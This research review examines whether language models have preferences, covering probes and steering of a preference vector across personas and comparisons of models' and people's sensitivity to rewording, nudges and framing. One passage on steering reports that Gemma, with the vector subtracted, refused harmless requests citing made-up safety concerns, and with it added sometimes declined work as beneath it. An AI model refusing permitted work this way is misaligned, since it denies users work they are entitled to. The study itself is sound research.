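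On the test tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A probe might achieve this just by recognizing topics if, for example, a model generally chose fiction tasks over crime tasks. To check, Gilg and colleagues trained the probe on all topics but one and tested it on the missing topic, for each of 14 topics in turn. The correlations fell only to 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. A probe trained on the output of a text encoder, a separate program that represents the content of a passage as numbers, predicted the utilities less well.

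They then kept the tasks the same and changed the persona. They paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics, added a response that carried out each task, and applied the probe at the end of the response. For the evil persona, they told the model it was Damien Kross, a man who takes pleasure in cruelty. The table shows the average score of the harmful tasks minus that of the harmless ones.

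| | Default Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Gemma's activations therefore favoured harmless tasks under the Assistant and harmful ones under the evil persona. The encoder received the same conversations, including the description of Kross, and its gap between harmless and harmful tasks shrank by about two-thirds but did not reverse. So the text may explain part of the shift, but probably not the reversal.

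The reversal occurred only in Gemma, though, and only when the researchers applied the probe after the response. In Qwen, and in both models when they applied the probe after the user's message, the gap shrank towards zero but did not change sign. The two models gave similar results in a different experiment. Gilg and colleagues wrote a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence, for example to make the character find talks about AI either fascinating or painfully dull. They then compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. The one task that matched the edited interest ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

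None of this shows that a model uses the preference vector when it chooses. To test that, Gilg and colleagues added the vector to Gemma's activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other, a technique called steering. At the highest strength they report, Gemma chose the task that had the vector added about 99% of the time, and it chose that same task about 1% of the time when they reversed the signs. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

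The same method barely worked on Qwen. In a small trial with ten pairs of tasks, steering at a strength that worked on Gemma moved Qwen's choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma. Steering up to 40 times as strong moved Qwen's choices by at most 17 points. When the researchers removed the vector's direction from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same, perhaps because other directions carry similar information.

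### Shared evaluation without shared preferences

Gilg and colleagues used the same probe to test whether personas share any of this mechanism. Besides the Assistant, they gave Gemma six personas: Aura, a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and the evil persona. They measured each persona's utilities separately, then applied the probe they had trained on the Assistant.

The evil persona is the most informative case because its utilities correlate negatively with the Assistant's, at −0.146. If the probe could detect only what the Assistant would like, its predictions should also correlate negatively with the evil persona's utilities. Instead, they correlated positively at 0.243, though this is a weak correlation that accounts for only about 6% of the variation in those utilities. A probe trained on any one of the seven personas also predicted each of the others' utilities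 better than the similarity between their preferences would suggest. Steering with the Assistant's vector worked on all six other personas, moving the average chance of choosing a task from about 5% to 95%.

These results are good evidence that Gemma's prompted personas share some machinery for evaluating tasks. Part of the internal signal that marks a task as attractive stays the same when the persona changes, but different tasks produce it.

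The probe results do not show that one set of preferences lies beneath all the personas. Gilg and colleagues tested for this by examining the probes' errors. If the Assistant's preferences persisted under every persona, a probe trained on one persona and applied to another should err towards the Assistant's preferences. The errors leaned mainly towards the persona the probe was trained on. After the researchers allowed for that, the remaining errors resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's. This counts against a hidden Assistant, but it is weaker evidence against a shoggoth, whose alien preferences need not resemble those of any persona in the experiment.

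The sharing may also depend on the model and on how it acquired the persona. Gilg and colleagues trained a sadist persona into Qwen's weights. The Assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the Assistant's at 0.05, so there was almost no transfer. But in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the Assistant's probe beat the baseline for all eleven personas that other researchers had trained. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may fit several sets of preferences into the same space, while larger ones can keep them separate.

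A sceptic could accept all of this, since a program that has to write many characters would benefit from a single mechanism for working out what each of them wants. But if Gemma uses such a mechanism, its choices depend on how well the tasks suit the current persona, not just on which words usually follow a prompt. Gemma would then have a tendency to respond to the tasks themselves, even if that tendency lasts only as long as the persona.

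### Preference or obedience

A description of an evil character is also an instruction to behave like one. The preference vector might therefore track how well a task fits the prompt's instructions. If so, the reversal under the evil persona would show only that Gemma had understood those instructions.

Gilg and colleagues partly answer this with their steering results. When they boosted the vector on one task's words, the evil persona chose that task, even if it was the harmless one. If the vector increased obedience, boosting it should have pushed the persona towards the harmful task, whichever task's words they altered. This rules out a simple obedience signal, but not a signal that means "this is the task to do", which would have the same effect without being a preference. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation based on instructions, or on how much a task stands out, could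 still be right.

They also point out that they trained the probe on the default Assistant, with no description of a character to obey. This is weak evidence on its own, since a signal for obedience could correlate with what the Assistant likes. The Llama experiment is stronger evidence because its personas came from training, and the probe worked without a persona prompt.

Another test used instructions that did not settle the choice. For example, the researchers told a model that it hated cheese, then offered it a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt gave a reason to avoid the problem but did not specify how much that reason should count against an interest in mathematics. Changes in the probe's scores still correlated at 0.86 with changes in the model's choices, so the probe tracked how the model resolved the conflict.

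Steering the default Assistant in open conversation also produced behaviour that does not look like obedience. Subtracting the vector made Gemma refuse harmless requests and cite made-up safety concerns, while adding it sometimes made Gemma turn down work as beneath it.

The evil persona's behaviour in open conversation fits the obedience explanation better. When the researchers asked Gemma what makes a meaningful life, it at first refused to play the part and recommended empathy and growth. After they added the vector, it praised betrayal and misfortune, as it had been prompted to. Gilg and colleagues interpret this as the vector strengthening whichever persona is active, but a more obedient model would also give that answer.

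## Whether models and people are moved by the same changes of wording

The human-comparison objection is much stronger if the same edits change both models' and people's answers, because whatever explains the change in people might also explain it in models. If models also change their answers after edits that people ignore, such as a typo or a new label, those changes have no parallel in people. Experiments that test only models, such as Oh and Demberg's study of labels, cannot show whether people would respond to the same edits.

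Researchers have sometimes assumed how people would respond to unusual prompts instead of checking. In 2022, Webson and Pavlick found that language models did unexpectedly well on tasks when their instructions were irrelevant or deliberately misleading. They assumed that people would do badly, so models seemed to read prompts differently from people. In 2023, Webson and colleagues tested this assumption on people and found it partly wrong. People also ignored irrelevant instructions and did the task well, but they followed misleading instructions faithfully, which the models did not do.

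### Survey questions and typos

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, took more care over the human side of the comparison. They chose five changes to survey questions that earlier researchers had found to move people's answers:

| Effect | Change to the question | What people tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | It asks whether they agree with a statement | Agree |
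| Allow/forbid asymmetry | It asks about forbidding something instead of not allowing it | Answer differently, though the two amount to the same thing |
| Response order | It lists the options in reverse | Favour options near the top, in written surveys |
| Opinion floating | It adds "don't know" to a scale with a middle option | Move from the middle option to "don't know" if they have no view |
| Odd/even scale | It leaves out the middle option | Choose options next to the middle, not the extremes |

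People also respond to surface changes, since reversing the options is one. The changes in the last two rows are different because they alter which answers are available. Someone who chose the middle option only because nothing fit better has a good reason to switch when "don't know" is added.

Tjuatja and colleagues applied these changes to questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel survey. They also made three kinds of typo, which earlier studies had found people can read through. The typos replaced occasional letters, swapped two letters inside a word, or scrambled every letter of a word except the first and last. This gave 2,578 pairs of questions, of which 739 tested the five survey effects and the rest tested typos. Nine models answered each version 50 times at temperature 1. Six were versions of Llama 2, one was a further-trained Llama 2 called Solar, and two were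 versions of GPT-3.5.

No model's answers shifted in the human direction on all five effects, and typos significantly shifted every model's answers in at least one test. The largest pretrained Llama 2 came closest to the human pattern, but typos shifted its answers on the questions for three of the five effects. Some of these shifts could be due to chance. Each model had 15 typo tests at the 5% level, so if the tests were independent, a model that typos never affected would still have about a 54% chance of showing at least one significant shift. But if typos affected none of the nine models, all nine would show one in fewer than one in 200 such experiments, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole result.

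Post-training made the Llama 2 models less like people in two ways. The chat versions generally responded less than the pretrained versions to the changes that move people, especially changes of wording such as replacing "not allow" with "forbid". They also responded more to typos. In the 27 typo tests where both versions shifted significantly, the chat version shifted further in 21, and its average shift across all 27 was 68% larger.

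Models also differed from people in which answers changed most easily. Wording influences people less when they are confident in their opinions, as the earlier calculation from prospect theory would suggest. Tjuatja and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how heavily its 50 answers favoured one option. Across the nine models, they found no consistent relationship between a model's confidence and how much the wording shifted its answers.

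The comparison has weaknesses. Tjuatja and colleagues took the direction of human effects from earlier surveys instead of asking people their own edited questions, so they could not compare the sizes of the shifts. Some of their edits also changed what was being asked, so people could give answers to the two versions that only look inconsistent. For example, one original question was whether voting is a privilege that can be limited, and the edited version was whether voting is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden in any way.

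The typos may also have been harder for the models than for people. A model processes text as tokens, and a scrambled word usually breaks into different, less familiar ones. A model that changes its answer may therefore have misread the question, in which case the change would not be evidence that it has no view.

### The same instructions for models and paid annotators

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and models the same edited instructions so that they would not have to assume a human baseline. The people were workers in the United States recruited through the website Prolific. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral 7B and Falcon3 7B. In the part of the study that included people, both groups rated how offensive texts were and identified the emotion in descriptions of events.

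For each task, Li and colleagues wrote a base prompt and nine edited versions. Ten people labelled each text under each prompt, and every model labelled it 100 times at temperature 0.6. Each person saw only one version of the instructions for a task, so they could not try to be consistent with an earlier version.

To measure how far an edit moved the answers, Li and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the shares of answers that went to each label under the two prompts, and M is the average of P and Q, the divergence is

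½ × sum over labels of P log(P/M) + ½ × sum over labels of Q log(Q/M)

The measure is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they overlap less. The average over all edits was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, which at first seems to show that people are more sensitive.

The human figure is inflated because it comes from so few answers. Suppose people are evenly split between two labels and the edit has no effect. With ten people under each prompt, the share choosing the first label will differ by 20 percentage points or more about half the time. With 100 answers under each prompt, a gap that large will appear less than 1% of the time. When an edit has no effect, the expected divergence is roughly (k − 1)/(4n) for k labels and n answers under each prompt, using natural logarithms. For five labels, this is about 0.1 with ten answers and 0.01 with 100.

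The results for individual edits also suggest that chance produced most of the human figure. The table averages the divergences over the five models. An asterisk marks the edits for which Li and colleagues found a statistically significant change in people's answers.

| Edit | Offensiveness: models | Offensiveness: people | Emotion: models | Emotion: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finer or coarser scale of labels | 0.47 | 0.35* | | |
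| Labels of different intensity | 0.33 | 0.33* | | |
| Synonyms for the labels | | | 0.42 | 0.44* |
| Request for a confidence score | 0.35 | 0.33* | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Labels reversed or shuffled | 0.27 | 0.32* | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Definitions added | 0.27 | 0.33* | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Labels in capitals | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Typos in the labels | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.34* |
| Request for an explanation | | | 0.18 | 0.32 |
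| Request to be careful | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.34* |
| Different conjunction in the list of labels | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Edits with no detectable effect on people still gave divergences of 0.29 to 0.32. The human baseline is therefore about 0.3, whereas a model can score as low as 0.02.

The spread across edits is more informative than the average, because chance adds a similar amount to every human score. The standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models. Differences between the five models don't fully explain the models' figure, since Llama 3.3 70B alone ranged from 0.03 to 0.53 on offensiveness. But Li and colleagues chose six of the nine edits for each task because those edits had moved the models most, least or by a middling amount. This selection widens the models' spread, and they chose no edits by their effect on people. Noise in the human scores may also have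 hidden some smaller effects.

People and models were sensitive to many of the same edits. On offensiveness, the five edits that moved the models most were the five that moved people significantly. On emotion, the two edits that moved the models most were synonyms for the labels and typos in the labels, and both also moved people. This overlap supports the human-comparison objection better than the averages do, but new labels do more than reword a question. For example, any careful reader might use a step added between two ratings on a scale.

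The models were more sensitive than people to some surface changes. Capitalizing the offensiveness labels gave a divergence of 0.45 for Falcon3 and 0.35 for Llama 3.1 8B, but did not detectably change people's answers. Shuffling the emotion labels changed all five models' answers but had no detectable effect on people's. Li and colleagues conclude that typos and reversed labels affect people less than models. In their tests, though, reversing the labels did change people's ratings of offensiveness, and one label typo changed their judgements of emotion.

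Asking people to be careful significantly changed their judgements of emotion, but the same request hardly changed any model's. This was the only clear effect that people showed and models did not. A person can respond to the request by spending longer on each text, but a model that answers with only a label cannot.

The significance tests probably make the human effects look more certain than they are. Li and colleagues treated every answer as independent, but each person labelled 20 texts, and a different group of people saw each prompt. One person who finds most things offensive would shift up to 20 answers, even if the edit didn't influence that person.

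A divergence also measures how far answers moved but not in which direction. Li and colleagues examined direction by comparing the models' answers with people's under every combination of prompts. For some edits, the models' answers were closer to people's when both had read the same version. With the new scale for offensiveness, for instance, Llama 3.1 8B's answers were 0.51 from those of people who used the same scale and 0.58 from those of people who used the original. Part of this difference is automatic, because two groups choosing from the same labels have more opportunity to agree.

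### Defaults, suggestions and cheaper information

People also respond to nudges, which steer a choice through how the options are presented, without ruling any out. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compares models' responses with people's, using a game adapted from one that Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths designed for people. The player sees a table in which each row is a prize and each column is a basket. The table shows the value of each prize but hides how many of each prize a basket holds. The player can pay to reveal individual cells, then chooses a basket and earns its total value minus the cost of revealing cells.

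For example, a basket with three 10-point prizes and seven 20-point prizes is worth 170 points, and a player who revealed two cells at 2 points each would keep 166. Choosing at random without revealing anything earns 150 points on average, while the best strategy earns about 184.

Fourteen models played the game as text. They ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model played about 300 to 340 rounds per type of nudge with each of three prompting methods. The human results came from the original experiment. In some rounds, the game offered a default basket that the player could accept at once. In others, it suggested a basket before or after the player's first choice, or highlighted one prize by making its cells cheaper to reveal.

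| Response | People | Models that differed significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the default basket | 88% | Seven models: 94% to 100% |
| Took an early suggestion | 35% | Eight models: more often than people |
| Took a late suggestion | 25% | Many models: 42% to 77%; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 13%; o3 Mini: 7% |
| Looked first at the highlighted prize when another was worth more | 57% | Eight models: 83% to 100% |

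Without the nudge, people chose the basket that would have been the default 51% of the time, and most models did so about as often. The nudge raised the rate by 37 percentage points in people and by roughly 50 in models such as GPT-4o, which always chose the default when nudged. The strongest models were closer to people. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people in any row of the table, and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed only in looking at the highlighted prize more often than people did.

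These nudges change more than the wording. The default is the basket with the most prizes, so it is usually a good choice. A suggestion reveals one high-value cell without deducting any points, and highlighting reduces the deduction for revealing a cell from 3 points to 1. A player who decides well should therefore respond to all three nudges to some extent, and following a nudge more often than people do is not always a mistake. With a default available, people earned 175 points on average and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179.

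Suggestions are better evidence of a fault, because the game chose the suggested baskets at random. People earned 171 and 174 points with suggestions and 171 without, while most of the models earned only 137 to 166. o3 Mini took early suggestions more often than people did and late ones much less often, although a suggestion's timing is unrelated to the basket's value. People also took early suggestions more often than late ones, but the difference was smaller.

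Cherep and colleagues also tested whether players benefited from better information. They revealed six cells at the start of a round and varied how useful those cells were. Most of the models, like people, earned more as the cells became more useful. People's average earnings rose from 163 to 170 to 175 points, and GPT-5's rose from 172 to 177 to 180. GPT-4o Mini stayed between about 130 and 138 points whichever cells it saw, less than it would have earned by choosing at random.

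However, similar results can come from different methods. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely revealed any cells, while GPT-4o Mini often paid to uncover whole rows or columns. Models and people revealed significantly different numbers of cells in nearly every comparison. Models remained more sensitive to nudges than people even when they were asked to reason step by step or shown rounds that people had played.

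More reasoning had mixed effects. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 chose the default 99% of the time and took early suggestions 64% of the time. With medium reasoning, it chose the default less often than people did and responded to suggestions much as they did. More reasoning also made GPT-5 less likely to look first at a highlighted prize that was not the most valuable, but it made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to do so. Cherep and colleagues estimate that running GPT-5 in the default game cost nearly 30 times as much with low reasoning as with minimal reasoning, and over 100 times as much with medium.

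In an earlier version of the work, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, which covered eight older models, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) suggest that training on human feedback may be partly responsible because it can teach models to go along with what users seem to want, though they did not test this. If they are right, post-training produced the models' extra willingness to take suggestions, which would count against the idea that the models simply do what people do in such games. A game with hidden prizes is also far from most of the decisions that people delegate to software. But in a further study by the same group, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), short persuasive statements also swayed models shopping on a realistic website.

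### Moral dilemmas with one detail changed

Models' and people's moral judgements seem to shift in the same direction, but not for quite the same reasons. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. They had GPT-4o generate up to three variations of each dilemma, all meant to make breaking the rule more attractive, and reviewed them by hand. They measured the shift as the probability of choosing to break the rule in the variation minus the probability in the original.

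| Variation | Change to the hostage dilemma | Average shift in people |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | The killing could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | 8.3 points |
| Emotion | A recording carries the hostages' screams and pleas | 10.5 points |
| Relationship | The hostages are your family | 12.2 points |

The 22 models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sauter and Schirmer asked each question in three forms and with the actions in both orders, ten times each at temperature 1, then averaged the answers. This largely cancels out the effects of labels and positions that made Oh and Demberg's results hard to interpret. Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, most of them by 5 to 15 percentage points, close to the size of the human shifts. Models that mostly kept to the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as far as those that did not.

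However, the order of the effects was reversed. Averaged over the models, stating the consequences had the largest effect and changing the relationship had the smallest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception and responded most to emotion and relationships.

The human ranking is uncertain because it comes from 132 unpaid volunteers who judged only 20 of the dilemmas. Most were under 35 and had a European background. Each volunteer saw one version of each dilemma, so about 33 people judged each version if the groups were equal in size. The gap between the largest and smallest human shifts is 3.9 points, and its standard error would be nearly 3 points even if every answer were independent. The models' averages come from many more dilemmas, and rewording may affect some of those differently.

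Sauter and Schirmer also asked whether rewording shifted models' judgements most in the same dilemmas where it shifted people's most. For the six models they report in detail, the rank correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.61, where 1 would mean the two orders were identical. Agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not predict these correlations well. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched people's judgements in only 35% of the original dilemmas but had the highest correlations for consequences and emotion, at 0.52 and 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people in half of the originals and had a correlation of 0.09 for relationships.

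With about 33 people per version, the measured human shift for a single dilemma could easily be 12 points too high or too low, which is as large as the average shift. Noise of this size would pull the correlations towards zero even if models and people responded identically, so the low correlations are weak evidence of a real difference.

The variations also change the facts of the dilemmas. Replacing strangers with the reader's family changes a fact that many people think is morally relevant, and the promise of fewer crimes gives a new reason to kill the gang's leader. Sauter and Schirmer therefore show that models and people often respond to the same kinds of reasons. That fits the view that models have dispositions about moral problems, but it is not evidence about reframings that do not change the facts.

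### Results for newer models

Most evidence that models respond to edits people ignore comes from older models. The Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 models Tjuatja and colleagues tested date from 2023 or earlier, and those in Li and colleagues' study came out in 2023 and 2024. The newest models compared with people are GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, but the experiments on them used nudges and moral details, not typos or new labels.

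Some evidence suggests that sensitivity to surface changes falls as models improve. Llama 3.3 70B was the steadiest of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, and the largest model in Oh and Demberg's experiment was the steadiest overall. Among the Llama 2 models, however, Tjuatja and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and sensitivity. Typos might affect a newer model as little as they affect a person, but testing this would require giving both the same edited questions.

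Models can also become steadier without becoming more like people. In Sauter and Schirmer's experiment, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than older ones when the moral details changed, while newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek shifted more. People shift by around 10 points on these dilemmas, so a model that stopped responding to the details altogether would be more consistent than a person but no closer to human judgement.

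## Whether human-like framing effects are copied from human text

Sceptics can attribute human-like framing effects in language models to the text the models learn from, which contains people's choices, their reasons and many published accounts of framing experiments. A model that predicts such text well should favour the sure option after a prompt about lives saved and the gamble after one about lives lost, even if it has no tendency of its own to seek or avoid risk.

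The sceptic's best answer to the human-comparison objection is that models copy human-like framing effects from human text. We would expect these effects from a model that imitates people, but not necessarily from one that has a disposition, since a disposition could take many forms. A model disposed to maximize expected payoffs, for example, would show no framing effects. Finding human-like effects therefore supports imitation at least as well as it supports a disposition. People are still a counterexample to the sceptic's premise, but a model's resemblance to them is no longer evidence that it decides as they do.

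The resemblance is also incomplete. *Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models* found that models show some human framing effects but not others. *Behavioral Economics of AI* found that as models become larger or more advanced, their answers about preferences become more human-like, while their answers about beliefs often become rational. Copying would explain the trend in preferences, but the trend in beliefs needs another explanation, such as post-training that rewards correct answers.

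### Whether a copied habit can be the model's own

People also learn habits of choice from others. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, points out that proverbs express much of prospect theory. "A bird in the hand is worth two in the bush" recommends a sure gain, and "desperate times call for desperate measures" recommends a gamble when things are going badly. If a woman grows up hearing the first proverb and takes sure gains all her life, her caution is still her own even though she learned it from other people.

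A tendency that a model learned from human text can still be one of its dispositions, because a model's dispositions are tendencies that training produces. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues say that models do not want anything, but that training gives them tendencies similar to preferences. Developers deliberately reward some of these, such as caution, while models pick up others from the text without anyone intending it.

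The origin of a model's cautious choices can still be evidence about whether the model is cautious. Pretraining teaches a model only to predict text, whereas a child who hears a proverb about being careful with money also spends money and sometimes regrets it. A model is therefore more likely than a child to learn to repeat cautious remarks without becoming cautious. Whether a model has done this depends on exactly what it copied.

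### Three kinds of copying

A model could acquire a human framing effect from text in three ways:

- **Recall:** it reproduces the results of a published experiment.
- **Copied talk:** it reproduces how people talk about gains and losses. For example, passages about a looming loss may often go on to urge drastic action.
- **A learned rule:** it has learned a general way of choosing that produces the effect, such as valuing outcomes from a reference point.

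These make different predictions:

| | Famous problem | Disguised version | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | The published effect | Little or no effect, unless the model recognizes the problem | No effect |
| Copied talk | An effect | An effect, if the words still suggest gains and losses | An effect that varies with how people discuss the subject, and may reverse |
| Learned rule | An effect | Much the same effect | An effect wherever there are similar gains and losses, even without a story |

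Recalling a published result and copying how people talk are both forms of imitation. A learned rule could be a disposition, because it would respond to amounts and probabilities. If the sure programme in the disease problem saved 300 people instead of 200, the prospect theory formula would favour it whether the outcomes were described as lives saved or as deaths. A model that was recalling the published result might still choose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths.

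It is hard to tell whether a model is copying how people talk or applying a rule it has learned, because even a disguised problem describes its gains and losses in words. An effect that varies by topic could still come from a rule, since people may follow different rules in different parts of life.

### Naming and disguising famous experiments

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested for recall by varying two features of classic psychology experiments. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the task was either the textbook version or one with the same structure and invented content.

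The clearest results come from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people working with the experimenter give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. About a third of real participants go along with them. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never did so unless the prompt named the experiment. When it did, the model conformed in 83.3% of textbook trials and in 39.2% of trials that used strings of symbols instead of lines. Llama 3.3 70B conformed often only when the prompt both named the experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative. It then conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials but 3.8% of trials with symbols, as we would expect if it were recalling the experiment.

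The framing effect, by contrast, appeared in gpt-oss-120B only when the prompt named it. When named, the effect was larger in a story about a fictional logistics failure than in the disease problem, so the model was not just repeating a memorized answer to one problem. Bose notes that an experiment's name can work as an instruction, and the model may have learned what a framing effect is and produced one when the prompt identified it as the subject of the study.

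Bose tested framing on only this model, and the six that Chandramouli and Gernand tested showed large framing effects without a label.

*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) disguised another famous problem, whether to divert a runaway trolley, as an aeroplane crash. Most models' answers to this version were inconsistent with their answers to the classic wording. This could be because the models recalled answers to the classic wording from their training text, but a plane crash may also raise considerations that a trolley does not.

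### Gains and losses in sport, careers and border disputes

Payne wrote new scenarios so that models could not have seen them in training. He gave them to GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each of these five setups answered every version 25 times. The options were always 0.5 points for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points, so all had an expected value of 0.5 points.

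One version of each scenario described an opportunity to gain, and the other a threatened loss. Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2 for risk, then subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average in the loss version. A positive difference means the model took more risk when facing a loss, as people usually do.

| Scenario | Average over the five models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
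| Championship game | +1.67 | +1.40, +1.84 |
| Border dispute | +0.43 | +0.24, +0.64 |
| Naval crisis | +0.32 | +0.23, +0.44 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.19 | −0.16, +0.45 |
| Business merger | −0.03 | −0.24, +0.12 |
| Trade route | −0.04 | −0.36, +0.08 |
| Career change | −0.51 | −0.60, −0.37 |

Payne argues that a model that had only memorized the lesson of prospect theory would gamble more whenever a choice was framed as a loss. He concludes that the models learned patterns of language that differ by subject, which is close to saying that they copied the effect from human text. The smaller average effect in French also fits this explanation, since a rule about gains and losses should work the same way in any language.

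However, the largest effects have a simpler explanation. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied with two minutes left. The safe option is certain to put the team ahead, while the boldest option has only a 25% chance of doing so. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, so half a point makes almost no difference and the coach has little to lose by gambling. GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for its choice.

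The career scenario also changes the facts. Its loss version includes widespread layoffs, which make a guaranteed job more attractive. A sound decision procedure could respond to these structural changes as the models did.

The border and naval scenarios are better tests because the two versions of each describe nearly the same situation. In English, all five models took more risk in the loss versions of both, though the effects were much smaller than in the championship game. In the military scenarios, o3 still took more risk when the text emphasized losses, even though it calculated the expected values correctly about 85% of the time. Payne did not give the scenarios to people, so it is unclear whether people would show the same differences between scenarios.

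He then gave GPT-4o and o3 the choice in mathematical notation, without a story. When the models were allowed to answer that the options were equally good, they did so in 396 of 400 answers. When they had to pick one, they took the certain option in all 399 valid answers. Neither result depended on whether the problem involved gains or losses.

This seems to be strong evidence that the framing effects are copied from human text, since a learned rule should still work without the story. But in the answers that Payne quotes, o3 treats an outcome's value as exactly proportional to its size. If the problem specified that straight-line value function, it ruled out framing effects, which depend on a curved one in the prospect theory formula.

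The models still preferred the certain option without a story, which is some evidence of a general rule. But in the answers Payne quotes, the certain option also came first, so a preference for the first option could have produced the same result.

### Smaller rewards sooner or larger ones later

People's choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later also depend on how someone presents them. The preprint *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports three human effects in models:

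- **Magnitude effect:** people are more patient when the sums are larger. In an example from *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, someone who is indifferent between $60 today and $120 in a year is likely to prefer $1,200 in a year to $600 today.
- **Sign effect:** people discount delayed gains more steeply than delayed losses.
- **Hidden-zero effect:** people are more patient when the sooner option mentions what they will not receive later. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) gives the example of someone who is indifferent between £100 today and £120 in 25 weeks. If the first option becomes "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks", they will prefer to wait.

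Only the hidden-zero effect is a framing effect in the strict sense. The others compare different amounts of money, or receiving money with paying it.

The models also differed from people in two ways. They did not show the decimal effect, in which people's patience changes when sums include odd cents. They also discounted delayed rewards exponentially, whereas people tend to discount them hyperbolically. The two formulas for the present value of an amount A after a delay of t are:

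- exponential: A × d^t, where d is between 0 and 1
- hyperbolic: A / (1 + k × t), where k is above 0

Suppose someone discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.2 per week. They value $110 in a week at about $92, so they would rather have $100 today. If both payments come ten weeks later, the $100 is worth about $33 to them and the $110 about $34, so they would rather wait for the larger sum. An exponential discounter never switches this way, because the extra delay reduces both values by the same proportion.

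The preprint takes these differences as evidence that the models were not simply reflecting published findings, which is reasonable because hyperbolic discounting is well known and a model that recalled the research should show it. But the models could still have copied their choices from text in other ways. Exponential discounting is the standard formula in finance, so they could have learned it from text about finance. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* attributes the human pattern to mistakes people make because delayed payoffs are hard to evaluate. A model that calculates more reliably than people do could copy their attitudes to waiting without making the same mistakes.

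Exponential discounting may not be typical of models either. Discounting implies that a later reward becomes more attractive as it grows or its delay shortens, but most models' choices in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) did not follow this pattern.

The preprint's explanation is that models copy the human-like effects from the way people talk. Models represent words and amounts as lists of numbers called embeddings, which tend to be closer together when their meanings are related. The embeddings of large sums were closer to those of words about delay and the future, so mentioning a large sum may push a model towards choosing the later reward.

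This is a specific mechanism, but the correlation does not show that the embeddings cause the choices. People may write about large sums and the future together because they are more patient when more money is at stake. The same embeddings could then be part of a learned rule that makes a model more patient for larger sums.

### Changing the emphasis and examining the activations

*Framing Matters* examines the internal workings of models to find the source of framing effects. The researchers assembled 24,070 scenarios about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They rewrote scenarios or options to favour the choice a model had originally rejected, and compared the results with those of plain paraphrases. The table gives the share of decisions that changed, averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

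| Rewriting | Decisions changed | Changed by plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasizes different values | 41% | 20% |
| Emphasizes short-term or long-term consequences | 30% | 20% |
| Describes one option more vividly | 13% | 15% |

The 41% figure probably overstates the effect of framing. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A model that checked the rewritten scenarios generally rated them as keeping the facts, but someone who believed the new description would have less reason to remove the post.

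A model processes text in a series of layers. To see how rewriting changed a decision, the researchers used the logit lens, which shows which words the model would be likely to produce if an earlier layer were the last. Cases where the decision changed differed from the others mainly in the middle and final layers. When the text emphasized timing, the logit lens showed words such as "immediate" and "instantly" for Mistral. The value-based rewrites produced no clear pattern of words.

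The researchers also built a correction method that removes directions associated with time and vividness from the activations. Rewrites about timing changed 13.3% of Llama's decisions with the full method and 45.6% without the removal step. These directions therefore appear to help cause the changed decisions, at least when the rest of the method is in place.

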